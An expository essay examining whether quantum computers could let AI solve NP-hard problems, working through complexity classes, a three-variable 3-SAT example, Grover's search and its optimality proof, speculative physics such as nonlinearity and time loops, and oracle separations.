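# Whether quantum computing would let AI systems solve NP-hard problems

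## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

A quantum computer works on the states of quantum particles, where an ordinary computer works on bits that are always either 0 or 1. Physicists proposed such machines in the 1980s. Since 1994 researchers have known that a large enough one could factor big numbers, and so break much of the internet's encryption, far faster than any published method on an ordinary computer. Many everyday puzzles, from timetabling to packing boxes, belong to a different family, the NP-hard problems, for which nobody has a method that stays fast as the puzzle grows. Popular writing about AI tends to run the two subjects together, in an argument that goes roughly like this:

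1. Hard search problems hold AI back, because the possibilities multiply too fast for any computer to go through them.
2. A quantum computer would solve such problems.
3. Quantum hardware would therefore remove the barrier, and perhaps bring superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Versions of this idea are easy to find. The technology writer John Koetsier (2026), in *Quantum computing + AI + agents = AGI?*, asked whether AI agents and quantum computing together might produce artificial general intelligence. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, tells managers that a quantum computer "explores vast solution spaces at once" where an ordinary one tests solutions in turn. That description is mistaken, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008), in *The Limits of Quantum Computers*, found the same mistake in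 a February 2007 issue of the *Economist*.

The argument is right that a machine that solved these problems quickly would change the world, and AI with it. Aaronson pointed out that its owner could use it to search every possible proof of a famous conjecture up to a billion symbols long, or to look for patterns in market data without understanding markets. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which AI proved in November 2026 without any such machine, so there is reason to doubt that hard search holds AI back in the way the argument needs. The argument runs into trouble when it claims that a quantum computer would be that machine, and testing this claim requires some exact definitions.

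### A formula with eight possible answers

Take three variables, x, y and z, each either true or false. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", a literal being a variable or its negation. The task is to find values that make every clause true. Here is a small one:

(x or y or z)
and (x or y or not-z)
and (x or not-y or z)
and (x or not-y or not-z)
and (not-x or y or z)
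and (not-x or not-y or z)
and (not-x or not-y or not-z)

Three variables allow eight assignments, and each clause rules out exactly one of them. For example, the top clause fails only when all three variables are false. The seven clauses rule out seven assignments, leaving x true, y false, z true, or 101 for short. Anyone given 101 can check it in a few seconds. Finding it by trial takes up to eight attempts, and that number doubles with each added variable.

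| Variables (n) | Assignments (2ⁿ) | Time to try all, at a billion per second | Time for n³ steps at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days | about a tenth of a millisecond |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years | a millisecond |

The right-hand column shows why computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the number of steps grows. **P** is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³ ("polynomial time"). One example is deciding whether the roads on a map connect every town to every other.

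**NP** is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time when given a solution. "Does this formula have a satisfying assignment?" is in NP, and 101 is the solution the computer would check. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem in polynomial time can check a "yes" answer by solving the problem itself.

**NP-complete** problems are the hardest in NP because a fast method for one gives a fast method for all. 3-SAT is a standard example. Stephen Cook, Richard Karp and Leonid Levin worked out the theory in the 1970s, showing that these problems can be translated into one another. In a draft of his article, Aaronson (2008) drew a small map for which any legal colouring with three colours gives the one satisfying assignment of a logical formula. Translations like this mean that a fast method for colouring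 maps would also solve formulas quickly.

**NP-hard** problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, but they don't have to be in NP. For example, finding the largest number of clauses in a Boolean formula that a single assignment can satisfy is NP-hard, but it isn't in NP because its answer is a number and NP contains only yes-or-no problems.

A problem can have a huge number of possible solutions and still be easy to solve, a point often missing from the popular argument. Suppose there are a thousand men and women and a list of who would marry whom. The number of possible pairings is astronomical. Yet in 1965, as Aaronson recounts, Jack Edmonds found a polynomial-time method that pairs everyone off whenever a full pairing exists, without going through the pairings one by one. NP-complete problems differ in that nobody has found a polynomial-time method for them.

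### What would count as solving a hard problem

Polynomial time is a worst-case standard, so a method must solve every input of a given size within the time limit, including the hardest. A problem can be NP-complete even if most of the cases that arise in practice are easy. For example, if a 3-SAT formula has a thousand variables in a row and each clause involves only three neighbours, a program can move along the row, tracking only which settings of the last two variables are still possible, and finish almost at once. So an engineer who learns that a scheduling problem is NP-hard still knows rather little about how hard next week's schedule will be to work out, and a quantum computer that does well on typical schedules has not thereby solved an NP-hard problem.

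Exact answers also differ from approximate ones. In the seven-clause formula, every wrong assignment breaks exactly one clause, so a blind guess satisfies at least six of the seven. Random guesses satisfy seven eighths of the clauses on average in any 3-SAT formula whose clauses each use three different variables. That is enough for someone who can accept some broken clauses, but not for someone who needs every clause satisfied. Approximation can also be hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been released the day before. The proof implies that for a range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation technique.

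Solving a problem faster is different from solving it in polynomial time. A computer a thousand times faster that tries every assignment can handle about ten more variables in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Better algorithms can gain much more than that and still take longer than polynomial time. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) rightly called it a foundational assumption of the field. But a running time of 2 to the power √n, for example, would be enough to refute the hypothesis, and at 10,000 variables that is still 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

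Whether a polynomial method exists is the P versus NP question, which has been open since 1971. Most researchers expect the answer to be no (P ≠ NP). The refutation weakened that expectation only slightly. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% because of it, then raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture in November. The same month, a public swarm of AI agents began working on the question. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, saw no sign that the swarm had brought an answer closer. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported rumors of results too dangerous to publish, but no proof in either direction has appeared.

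### Trying every answer at once

A qubit is a physical system, such as the spin of an electron, that gives either 0 or 1 when measured. Three qubits can give eight results, 000 to 111, which match the eight assignments of the formula. Before measurement, the three qubits are described by eight numbers called **amplitudes**, one for each result. An amplitude is a complex number, and its squared size is the probability of seeing that result, so the eight squares add up to 1. A state in which several results have non-zero amplitudes is a superposition.

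The list of amplitudes grows very quickly with the number of particles. For 1,000 particles it has about 10³⁰⁰ entries, which Aaronson noted is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A natural hope is that a computer could use all those numbers.

The obvious plan for the seven-clause formula starts with three qubits at 000. A standard operation, the Hadamard gate, turns each qubit's definite 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, which gives all eight assignments an amplitude of 1/√8, or about 0.35. A circuit then evaluates the formula and records in a fourth qubit whether each assignment satisfies it. After one pass, the state contains all eight assignments, each paired with the correct result, so in that sense the machine has tried every answer at once.

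**Measurement** gives one result at random, with probabilities set by the amplitudes, and destroys the rest of the superposition. Each assignment has probability (1/√8)² = 1/8. Seven times out of eight, the user gets a wrong assignment, marked "false," and has to start again from 000. Flipping three coins and checking the result by hand works just as well. With 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, the chance of success per run is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

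Aimone, in *Introduction to Quantum Computation*, a set of lecture notes from the Swiss university EPFL, lists the "all answers at once" story as a common misconception for this reason. When rumours of broken encryption spread in November 2026, one angry reader still insisted that only a quantum computer "that processes 0s and 1s simultaneously" could threaten cryptography. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, noted that the reader was an investor in the quantum computing company D-Wave. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Google Quantum AI founder Hartmut Neven*, reported Neven's view that recent progress supports the idea of computation "in many parallel universes". Whether or not this idea is correct, the probabilities are the same and the user still reads one result.

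The advantage of quantum computers over coin flips is **interference**. Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative, so contributions to the same result can cancel. Three qubits are enough to show how well or how badly this can work.

We can start again from the equal superposition and use a circuit that flips the sign of the amplitude of every assignment that passes some test. Measuring now wouldn't show which assignments passed, since squaring removes the sign. If we instead apply the Hadamard gate to all three qubits again, the new amplitude of each result is a sum of eight contributions, one from each old amplitude. Each contribution has size 1/8, and some are negative.

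Suppose the test is whether an odd number of variables in some hidden selection are true, and the selection is x and z. The test flips four of the eight signs. For the result 101, all eight contributions are then positive and add up to 1. For each of the other results, four are positive and four negative, so they cancel. The user therefore reads 101 with certainty, and the 1s mark the hidden variables. This takes one use of the test, while an ordinary computer would need three.

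Now suppose the test is the seven-clause formula. Only 101 passes, so only one sign flips. After the second round of Hadamard gates, 000 has amplitude 3/4 and is measured with probability 9/16. Each of the other seven results, including 101, has an amplitude of size 1/4 and a probability of 1/16. The chance of reading the satisfying assignment is therefore half the 1/8 chance of guessing it at random.

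The operations were the same in both cases. In the hidden-selection test, the flipped signs form a regular pattern across all eight assignments, which the final gates can turn into a single answer. A single satisfying assignment produces almost no pattern for those gates to use. Grover's algorithm uses a better follow-up for that case, but it needs about 2ⁿᐟ² steps for n variables. For 100 variables that is 2⁵⁰ steps, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, but the number of steps still grows exponentially.

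### Where quantum computers sit, and why factoring does not settle it

**BQP** is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third. The one third is arbitrary, because repeating the computation and taking the majority answer makes the error probability shrink exponentially. Aimone adds the condition that an ordinary computer must be able to write down the quantum circuit for each input size in polynomial time. Without this condition, a designer could do the hard part of the computation while designing the circuit, and that work wouldn't count toward the running time.

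Researchers have proved this chain, in which each class contains the one before it:

P ⊆ BPP ⊆ BQP ⊆ PP ⊆ PSPACE

BPP is the set of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time if it can flip coins and may err up to a third of the time. It lies inside BQP because measuring a qubit in equal superposition works as a fair coin flip. PP is defined the same way as BPP, except that the program only has to be right more than half the time, by any margin. PSPACE is the set of problems an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains BQP. Each final amplitude of a quantum computation is a sum over all the paths the computation could have taken, and an ordinary computer can add up those paths one at a time and reuse the same memory, though it may need exponential time. So a quantum computer can't solve anything that an ordinary one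 could never solve, and the only question is whether it can solve some problems faster.

NP also lies inside PSPACE, since a computer can try candidate solutions one after another in the same memory, so the chain leaves open how NP and BQP relate. Nobody has proved that NP lies in BQP, which would take a fast quantum method for 3-SAT or another NP-complete problem. Nobody has proved the opposite either. That would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP, because BQP contains P, so any NP problem outside BQP would also lie outside P. A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the quantum question, but if P equals NP, ordinary computers could solve these problems fast and there would be no need for quantum hardware here. Experts think quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems fast. Richard Jozsa, a quantum computing pioneer at Cambridge, told Freiberger (2015) in *What can quantum computers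 do?*, "We don't think we can."

People who believe quantum computers could solve NP-hard problems efficiently often have factoring in mind. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors an n-digit number in polynomial time by exploiting a periodic pattern in the problem. The number of steps grows roughly as n² or n³, depending on the account, while the best published classical methods take roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n. Factoring is in NP, because proposed factors can be checked by multiplying them together. If it were also NP-complete, Shor's algorithm could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

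Hardly anyone believes that factoring is NP-complete. Factoring can be written as a yes-or-no question: does this number have a prime factor between a and b? The full list of prime factors proves the answer either way. Satisfiability seems to be different. Adding an eighth clause, (not-x or y or not-z), to the example leaves no assignment that works, but for large formulas nobody knows a type of short proof that would always confirm a "no". If factoring were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have short proofs for both answers, which few researchers expect. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for factoring, but nobody knows how to turn a fast method for factoring into one for 3-SAT.

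Even the classical difficulty of factoring is an assumption, and it was questioned in late 2026, when rumours spread that an AI lab had found a polynomial-time method for ordinary computers. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. Google had released papers on factoring, but according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), they gave a stronger justification for the running time of the best existing method and did not make it faster. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet, but they did not name the systems or publish the methods. If a fast classical factoring method did come out, Shor's algorithm would no longer be evidence that quantum computers are exponentially faster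 at anything, and 3-SAT would be no easier than before.

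## Grover's search and the proof that black-box search can go no faster

The quantum circuit for the seven-clause formula stopped too early. After the sign flip on 101, the only satisfying assignment, the last Hadamard gates left more than half of the probability on 000. The circuit can correct this by flipping the sign of every result except 000 and then applying the Hadamard gates again. Grover (1996) showed in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* that repeating the full cycle of sign flips and Hadamard gates moves amplitude onto the marked item, wherever that item is. His example was a phone directory with N names in random order. An ordinary computer needs N/2 lookups on average to find one name, and a quantum computer needs about √N.

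The cycle uses the formula only in the sign flip on 101. A circuit checks the formula on every assignment in the superposition and flips the sign of the amplitude wherever the check succeeds. It then erases its intermediate results by reversing the computation that produced them, because leftover results would stop the amplitudes from interfering. Building this circuit requires knowing how to check a solution, but not the solution itself. Each use of the circuit is one query. The query model, also called the black-box model, counts only queries, and the algorithm cannot use any information about how the circuit checks an assignment.

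### Two iterations on eight assignments

Together, the three operations after the sign flip reflect each amplitude about the mean. If m is the mean of the eight amplitudes, an amplitude a becomes 2m − a, so an amplitude below the mean ends up the same distance above it. One iteration consists of the sign flip followed by this reflection.

In units of the starting amplitude, 1/√8, all eight amplitudes start at 1. The sign flip changes the amplitude of 101 to −1 and leaves the other seven unchanged, so the mean drops to 0.75. The reflection then takes each of the seven to 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and takes 101 to 2 × 0.75 + 1 = 2.5. The chance of reading 101 is now 2.5²/8, or 78%. An ordinary computer that checks one assignment, and guesses among the rest if the check fails, is right 25% of the time.

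| Iterations | Amplitude of 101 (in units of 1/√8) | Amplitude of each other assignment | Chance of reading 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 2.75 | −0.25 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 1.625 | −0.875 | 33.0% |

A third iteration makes 101 less likely to be read. The state can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 whose height is the amplitude of 101 and whose horizontal extent is the combined amplitude of the other seven assignments. The arrow starts 20.7 degrees above the horizontal. The sign flip reflects it across the horizontal axis, and the reflection about the mean reflects it across the line along which it started. Reflecting the arrow across two lines 20.7 degrees apart rotates it by twice that angle, so each iteration turns it by 41.4 degrees, first to 62.1, then to 103.5, then to 144.9. The chance of reading 101 is the square of the arrow's height, which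 peaks at 90 degrees. The second iteration turns the arrow slightly past that peak, and the third turns it much further past.

### From eight assignments to a large formula

With N possible inputs and one solution, the arrow starts at an angle θ whose sine is 1/√N, and after T iterations its angle is (2T + 1)θ. The search should stop when this angle is close to a right angle, or π/2 radians. For large N, θ is very nearly 1/√N, so (2T + 1)/√N ≈ π/2 and T is about (π/4)√N. For a million inputs, Grover's search makes 785 queries, while an ordinary search makes 500,000 on average.

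Grover's search is faster because the probability of measuring the solution is the square of its amplitude. Early in the search, each query adds about 2/√N to the amplitude, so after k queries the amplitude is about 2k/√N and the probability is about 4k²/N. Checking k inputs one by one finds the solution with a probability of only k/N.

The last few iterations add very little to the chance of success, because the arrow is almost upright. Zalka, in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, calculated that stopping early, and starting again if the result is wrong, lowers the average number of queries by about 12%. Deciding when to stop is harder if the user doesn't know how many solutions exist, because the arrow turns faster when there are more. The usual remedy is to run a random number of iterations, check the result on an ordinary computer, and allow longer runs after each failure.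 This multiplies the number of queries by only a constant factor. After enough failures, the user can conclude with high confidence that the formula has no solution.

A formula with n variables has N = 2ⁿ assignments, so Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4) × 2ⁿᐟ² queries. For 100 variables, that is about 9 × 10¹⁴. A quantum computer making a billion queries per second would finish in ten days, while an ordinary computer at the same speed would take 40 trillion years. That rate is wildly optimistic for quantum hardware, and even then 200 variables would take about 30 trillion years. The algorithm roughly doubles the number of variables that blind search can handle in a given time. Grover acknowledged that this falls short of a polynomial-time method for NP-complete problems, which would need a number of steps that grows as a power of log N, and therefore of n. √N is far larger.

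The comparison so far is with an ordinary computer that also searches blindly. But ordinary algorithms can use the formula's structure, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives one that takes fewer steps than Grover's search on large enough formulas. Those formulas may have to be far too large to occur in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that OpenAI's algorithm for the same task remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

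### Why no quantum algorithm can do better

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that no sequence of quantum operations can find the solution in far fewer queries than Grover's algorithm. According to Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, they had the result in 1994, before Grover found the algorithm that reaches this limit.

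In the proof, an opponent hides the solution from an arbitrary quantum algorithm. The algorithm makes T queries to a black box with N possible inputs. Between queries it can do any amount of other computing, which doesn't count toward T.

The opponent first runs the algorithm on an empty box, which returns "no" for every input. At each query, the computer is in a superposition of queries to many inputs. An input's weight is the probability that a measurement at that moment would find the computer querying it. The weights at each query add up to at most 1, so over all T queries they add up to at most T. With N inputs, at least one must have a total weight of at most T/N. The opponent puts the solution at that input.

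Now the algorithm runs again on the changed box, which differs only in its answer for one input. Suppose that at some query in the empty run, the part of the state querying this input had size a, so its weight was a². Changing the answer can at most reverse the sign of that part, from a to −a, which moves the state a distance 2a.

After the query, the algorithm applies the same operations in both runs. Quantum operations preserve the distance between two states, much as turning a sheet of paper preserves the distance between two dots on it. These operations therefore can't widen the gap created by the query. The gaps from different queries can add up, so the two final states are at most 2(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_T) apart.

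The opponent chose the input so that the squares of these sizes add up to at most T/N. Under this constraint, the sum of the sizes is largest when they are all equal, at 1/√N each. The total distance is therefore at most 2T/√N.

A working algorithm must report "no solution" in the first run and "solution" in the second, each with probability at least two thirds. The probability of any report differs between two states by at most the distance between them, so that distance must be at least one third. Therefore, T is at least √N/6. Any algorithm that treats a 100-variable formula as a black box needs nearly 200 trillion queries.

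Zalka gave a version of the argument that averages over all hiding places, so it doesn't rely on an opponent who studies the algorithm before choosing one. It shows that the squares of the N distances add up to at most 4T². Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs and the algorithm makes a trillion queries. Then the final state moves by more than 0.1 for fewer than one hiding place in 3,000, and for all the others, the algorithm can barely detect that a solution exists. Measuring partway through and adapting the later steps doesn't help either, since a quantum computer can always postpone its measurements to the end without making extra queries.

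Grover's algorithm comes very close to this bound, and the proof shows why. On an empty box, all the amplitudes stay equal, because reflecting equal numbers about their mean changes nothing. Every input therefore has a weight of exactly 1/N at every query, so the opponent cannot pick an input that the algorithm queries with less weight than the others.

The averaged argument gives a lower bound of about 0.71√N queries for a search that succeeds with certainty, and Grover's algorithm uses about 0.79√N, so an algorithm 10% faster still seemed possible. Zalka closed this gap by noticing that the small movements of the state can't all point in the same direction. A quantum state always has length 1, so the movements follow an arc, and the straight-line distance between its ends is shorter than the sum of the steps. Accounting for this shows that no quantum algorithm has a higher average chance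 of success than Grover's for any number of queries up to about (π/4)√N. With eight assignments and one query, the highest possible chance is 78%. *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem* (2008) later gave a second proof of exact optimality. Zalka also proved that running many quantum computers side by side does no better than dividing the inputs among them.

These results apply to black boxes, which an algorithm can query but not look inside. A formula is different because the algorithm can read its clauses. Bennett and colleagues stressed that their results don't rule out a fast quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems. They established that "there is no black-box approach" to such an algorithm, and they proved the same for a box filled at random. The theorem does rule out the machine in the popular argument, which is supposed to solve problems quickly by trying every answer at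 once, without any insight into the particular problem. Unlike most statements about hard problems, the theorem doesn't depend on assuming that P differs from NP.

### What would break the limit

The proof relies on an assumption about physics, which is that later operations preserve the distance between two states. Quantum mechanics guarantees this because its operations are linear, meaning that they act on each part of a superposition independently of the others, and unitary, meaning that they also keep the total probability at 1. If the parts of a superposition are pictured as parallel universes, Aaronson writes, linearity stops the one with the solution from "telling all the other universes about it". Theorists have worked out what computers could do if either property failed.

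Abrams and Lloyd, in *Nonlinear quantum mechanics implies polynomial-time solution for NP-complete and #P problems*, dropped the assumption that quantum mechanics is linear. Their computer checks the formula once, on a superposition of all assignments, and writes the result in an extra qubit, the flag. It then applies Hadamard gates to the other qubits and measures them. They all read 0 at least a quarter of the time, and the flag then has amplitudes for 0 and 1 in the ratio (2ⁿ − s) to s, where s is the number of solutions. For the seven-clause formula the ratio is 7 to 1, so the flag reads 1 with probability 1/50. For 100 variables and one solution, the amplitude for 1 is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and no realistic number of measurements would distinguish this flag from that of a formula with no solution.

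Ordinary quantum gates can't make those two cases easier to distinguish, because they preserve the angle between states. A nonlinear gate could increase that angle. If each use doubled a small angle, about 100 uses would be enough, after a single query. The same method also counts the solutions. The "#P" in the title refers to this counting, which researchers believe is even harder than detecting whether a solution exists.

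Even in theory, a gate that magnifies tiny differences also magnifies tiny errors. Abrams and Lloyd described a second algorithm that they considered robust against small errors, at least in one nonlinear theory proposed by the physicist Steven Weinberg. Aaronson was not convinced, because a gate the algorithm relies on might still magnify errors exponentially.

The larger problem is that nobody has found any nonlinearity. Abrams and Lloyd thought quantum mechanics was "in all likelihood exactly linear". Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown that most nonlinear variants would let people send signals faster than light. More recently, David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran constructed a variant that avoids this problem and that experimenters could test. *Experimental limit on non-linear state-dependent terms in quantum theory* (2022) reports no sign of the effect and bounds its strength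 at 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with about 10⁻⁵ from earlier data. *Test of Causal Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics by Ramsey Interferometry* (2022) reports a limit of 5.4 × 10⁻¹² from an experiment on a vibrating calcium ion, and *An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2024) reports a still tighter one from a cryogenic experiment. These experiments make the idea look less and less likely, but they can't rule it out, because no measurement can show that the nonlinearity is exactly zero, and in the idealised analysis a weaker nonlinearity would still work but take longer to exploit.

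Another way to break the limit is **postselection**, the power to choose how a measurement comes out. A user could guess an assignment at random, choose the outcome in which the formula is true, and read off a solution. Discarding failed runs has the same effect, but with 100 variables and one solution, a user would discard about 2¹⁰⁰ runs for every one kept. Aaronson's *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* shows that a quantum computer with postselection could efficiently solve exactly the problems in PP, the class in which a randomized program only has to be right more than half the time. PP contains NP, as well as problems such as deciding whether most assignments satisfy a formula.

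This result shows that the limit doesn't follow from linearity alone. A gate that shrank the amplitude of every assignment marked "false" to a thousandth of its size and left the rest alone would be linear but not unitary, and the probabilities would have to be scaled back up to a total of 1. Applied to the equal superposition for the seven-clause formula, it would give 101 a probability of more than 99.999%. A different probability rule would have a similar effect. Aaronson showed that if probabilities came from any fixed power of the amplitude's size other than the square, a quantum computer could simulate postselection and solve every problem in PP.

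Some physicists have seriously considered changes like these to explain what happens to information inside black holes. Bao, Bouland and Jordan (2015), in *Grover search and the no-signaling principle*, examined four modifications inspired by that work and found that each one that beats Grover's limit also permits faster-than-light signals.

The simplest of the four is a machine that copies an unknown qubit, which quantum mechanics forbids. Suppose Alice and Bob, far apart, share a pair of qubits that always give matching results. If Alice measures hers, Bob's qubit takes a definite value and all his copies of it agree, but if she doesn't, his copies give a random mixture of 0s and 1s. Bob can therefore tell at once whether she measured. The machine would also solve NP-hard problems with a single query, by magnifying small differences much as Abrams and Lloyd's gates do.

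Bao and colleagues also quantified the link between faster search and faster-than-light signalling under the altered probability rule. If the rule's exponent is 2 + δ, an algorithm on m qubits can search with fewer than √N/24 queries only if the magnitude of δ is at least 1/(12m), and a deviation that large would also allow signalling with a reasonable number of qubits. This gives a physical reason to trust the search limit, since faster-than-light signals would upset the order of cause and effect. But the result covers only the theories they analysed, and they could not extend it to nonlinear evolution in general.

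The most extravagant proposal uses **closed timelike curves**, paths through spacetime that return to their own past. A model by David Deutsch rules out paradoxes by allowing only consistent histories, in which whatever comes out of the loop matches what went in. A programmer could exploit this with a short program that reads an assignment as a binary number, leaves it unchanged if it satisfies the formula, and otherwise adds 1, going from 111 back to 000. Given 000, the program returns 001, so that history is inconsistent. Only 101, which satisfies the formula, comes back unchanged. If the computer sends the program's output back in time to serve as its input, the only consistent history is the one in which the input is already 101.

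Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, proved that a computer with access to a closed timelike curve, or time loop, could solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. These are the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take, and researchers believe the class is much larger than NP. With a time loop, an ordinary computer would be as powerful as a quantum one, so there would be little reason to build quantum hardware. Each trip round the loop must take polynomial time, so the computer can't work for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years and send the answer back. The speedup comes entirely from the requirement that events in the loop be consistent with each other.

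*Quantum Computational Complexity in the Presence of Closed Timelike Curves* shows that qubits interacting with a time loop evolve nonlinearly, so time loops are closely related to nonlinear gates. Some researchers doubt that either would help, and a paper cited in *Perfect state distinguishability and computational speedups with postselected closed timelike curves* (2010) argues that neither has been shown to speed up computation dramatically when an adversary picks the problem. The dispute doesn't matter in practice at present, since nobody knows of any time loops.

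### Hardness as a principle of physics

Based on these cases, Aaronson proposes considering a new principle of physics, comparable to the ban on faster-than-light signals. Under this principle, the NP Hardness Assumption, no physical process can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. A physicist who accepted it would reject nonlinear corrections to quantum mechanics and closed timelike curves from the outset. Aaronson also gives a concrete version, in which no physical procedure can determine within 10⁸⁰ seconds, with even a two-thirds chance of being right, whether each possible network of 10⁸ points contains 10⁷ points that are all connected to one another.

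The evidence is mostly a record of plausible ideas that failed. One is to leave a computer running, fly off at nearly the speed of light, and come home when it has finished. The traveller would age very little, but making an exponentially long computation pass in a short time for the traveller takes an exponential amount of energy. Another idea, from computer science folklore, is that soap films between two glass plates form the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, which is NP-hard to find. When Aaronson tried this with three or four pegs, the soap usually formed the shortest network. With more pegs it often didn't, and dipping the same pegs again could produce a different network.

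The case for the principle is weaker where it relies on the modified theories. Abrams and Lloyd suggest, as does Aaronson, that the absurd power of nonlinear computers is evidence that quantum mechanics is linear. But linearity is a large part of why physicists think quantum search is slow, so this argument should persuade only someone who already has other reasons to think that nature can't solve hard problems quickly.

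Aaronson finds another objection more interesting: why assume that NP-complete problems, in particular, are physically intractable? A physicist in 1990 could have assumed the same about factoring, and would have wrongly ruled out quantum computers four years before Shor's algorithm. Aaronson replies that fast factoring was an ordinary surprise, while a fast method for NP-complete problems would be "an almost metaphysical breakthrough", because it would let people find the shortest description of almost any data and so predict much of what they now can't. His reply explains why such a method would be astonishing, but gives no reason why nature should forbid it.

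He also concedes that mathematics alone could refute the NP Hardness Assumption, through a proof that P equals NP, whereas no theorem could overturn the second law of thermodynamics. He therefore suggests splitting the assumption into a mathematical part and a physical part. The mathematical part consists of conjectures such as P ≠ NP. Such conjectures can be false even when they are widely trusted, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 showed. The physical part is the claim that no process in nature gives an exponential speedup for black-box search. For quantum computers this claim is a theorem, and it would remain one even if P equaled NP.

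## What oracle separations show about NP and quantum computers

The limit on black-box search concerns one task, finding a marked input, whereas the question of whether quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems concerns whole classes of problems. Complexity theorists connect the two by giving every computer the same black box to consult, called an **oracle**. Bennett and colleagues compare it to a subroutine that takes one unit of time per call, however hard its task is. A statement about P, NP or BQP is true "relative to" an oracle if it is true when all the computers involved can consult that oracle.

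### From counting queries to comparing classes

Suppose an oracle answers yes or no to every string, and the problem is to decide, for a given length n, whether it answers yes to at least one n-bit string. This problem is in NP relative to the oracle, because a string that gets a yes is a solution, and one query checks it. The proof in the previous section shows that a quantum computer needs at least 2ⁿᐟ²/6 queries. Each query takes at least one step, so no polynomial-time program can make enough queries once n is large. For example, a program that runs for n¹⁰ steps can't make enough when n is 150 or more.

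The argument so far gives a different oracle for each program, but a separation needs a single oracle that makes every program fail. Programs are finite texts, so a theorist can list them and build the oracle by going down the list. For each program, the theorist picks a length at which no earlier program has queried the oracle, then sets the answers at that length so that the program gets the problem wrong. NP is not contained in BQP relative to the finished oracle.

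Bennett and colleagues (1997) proved that separating NP from what quantum computers can solve efficiently does not require a specially constructed oracle. Let T(n) be any running time that grows more slowly than 2ⁿᐟ², meaning that T(n)/2ⁿᐟ² approaches zero. Relative to a random oracle, with probability 1, NP contains problems that quantum computers cannot solve in time T(n).

The oracle replies to each n-bit string with n random bits, and the problem is to decide whether any string gets a reply of all 1s. When n is large, about 37% of random oracles have no such string, and another 37% have exactly one. Changing a single reply turns an oracle with none into an oracle with one. For most choices of the string, a program that makes far fewer than 2ⁿᐟ² queries behaves almost the same before and after the change, so it must be wrong on many of these oracles. Its chance of failure is at least one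 in eight for every large n, whatever the oracle replies at other lengths. Because there are infinitely many lengths, its chance of never failing is zero. All such programs can be put in a single list, so the chance that any of them never fails is also zero. The bound can't be raised, because Grover's algorithm solves NP problems relative to any oracle in time of order 2ⁿᐟ².

Another theorem in the paper concerns NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs. Factoring has such proofs, and quantum computers can factor. The oracle in this theorem is a random permutation of the n-bit strings, so each string is the reply to exactly one query. The problem is to decide, given a string y, whether the query that produces y begins with a 1. Anyone who knows that query can prove either answer by making it once. For any T(n) that grows more slowly than 2ⁿᐟ³, with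 probability 1, quantum computers cannot solve all of NP ∩ coNP in time T(n) relative to this oracle. For n = 100, 2ⁿᐟ³ is about 10 billion. Bennett and colleagues saw no sign that the 3 was fundamental, and Andris Ambainis later raised the bound for inverting a permutation to the order of 2ⁿᐟ². Shor's factoring algorithm must therefore depend on something more specific about factoring than the existence of short proofs for both answers.

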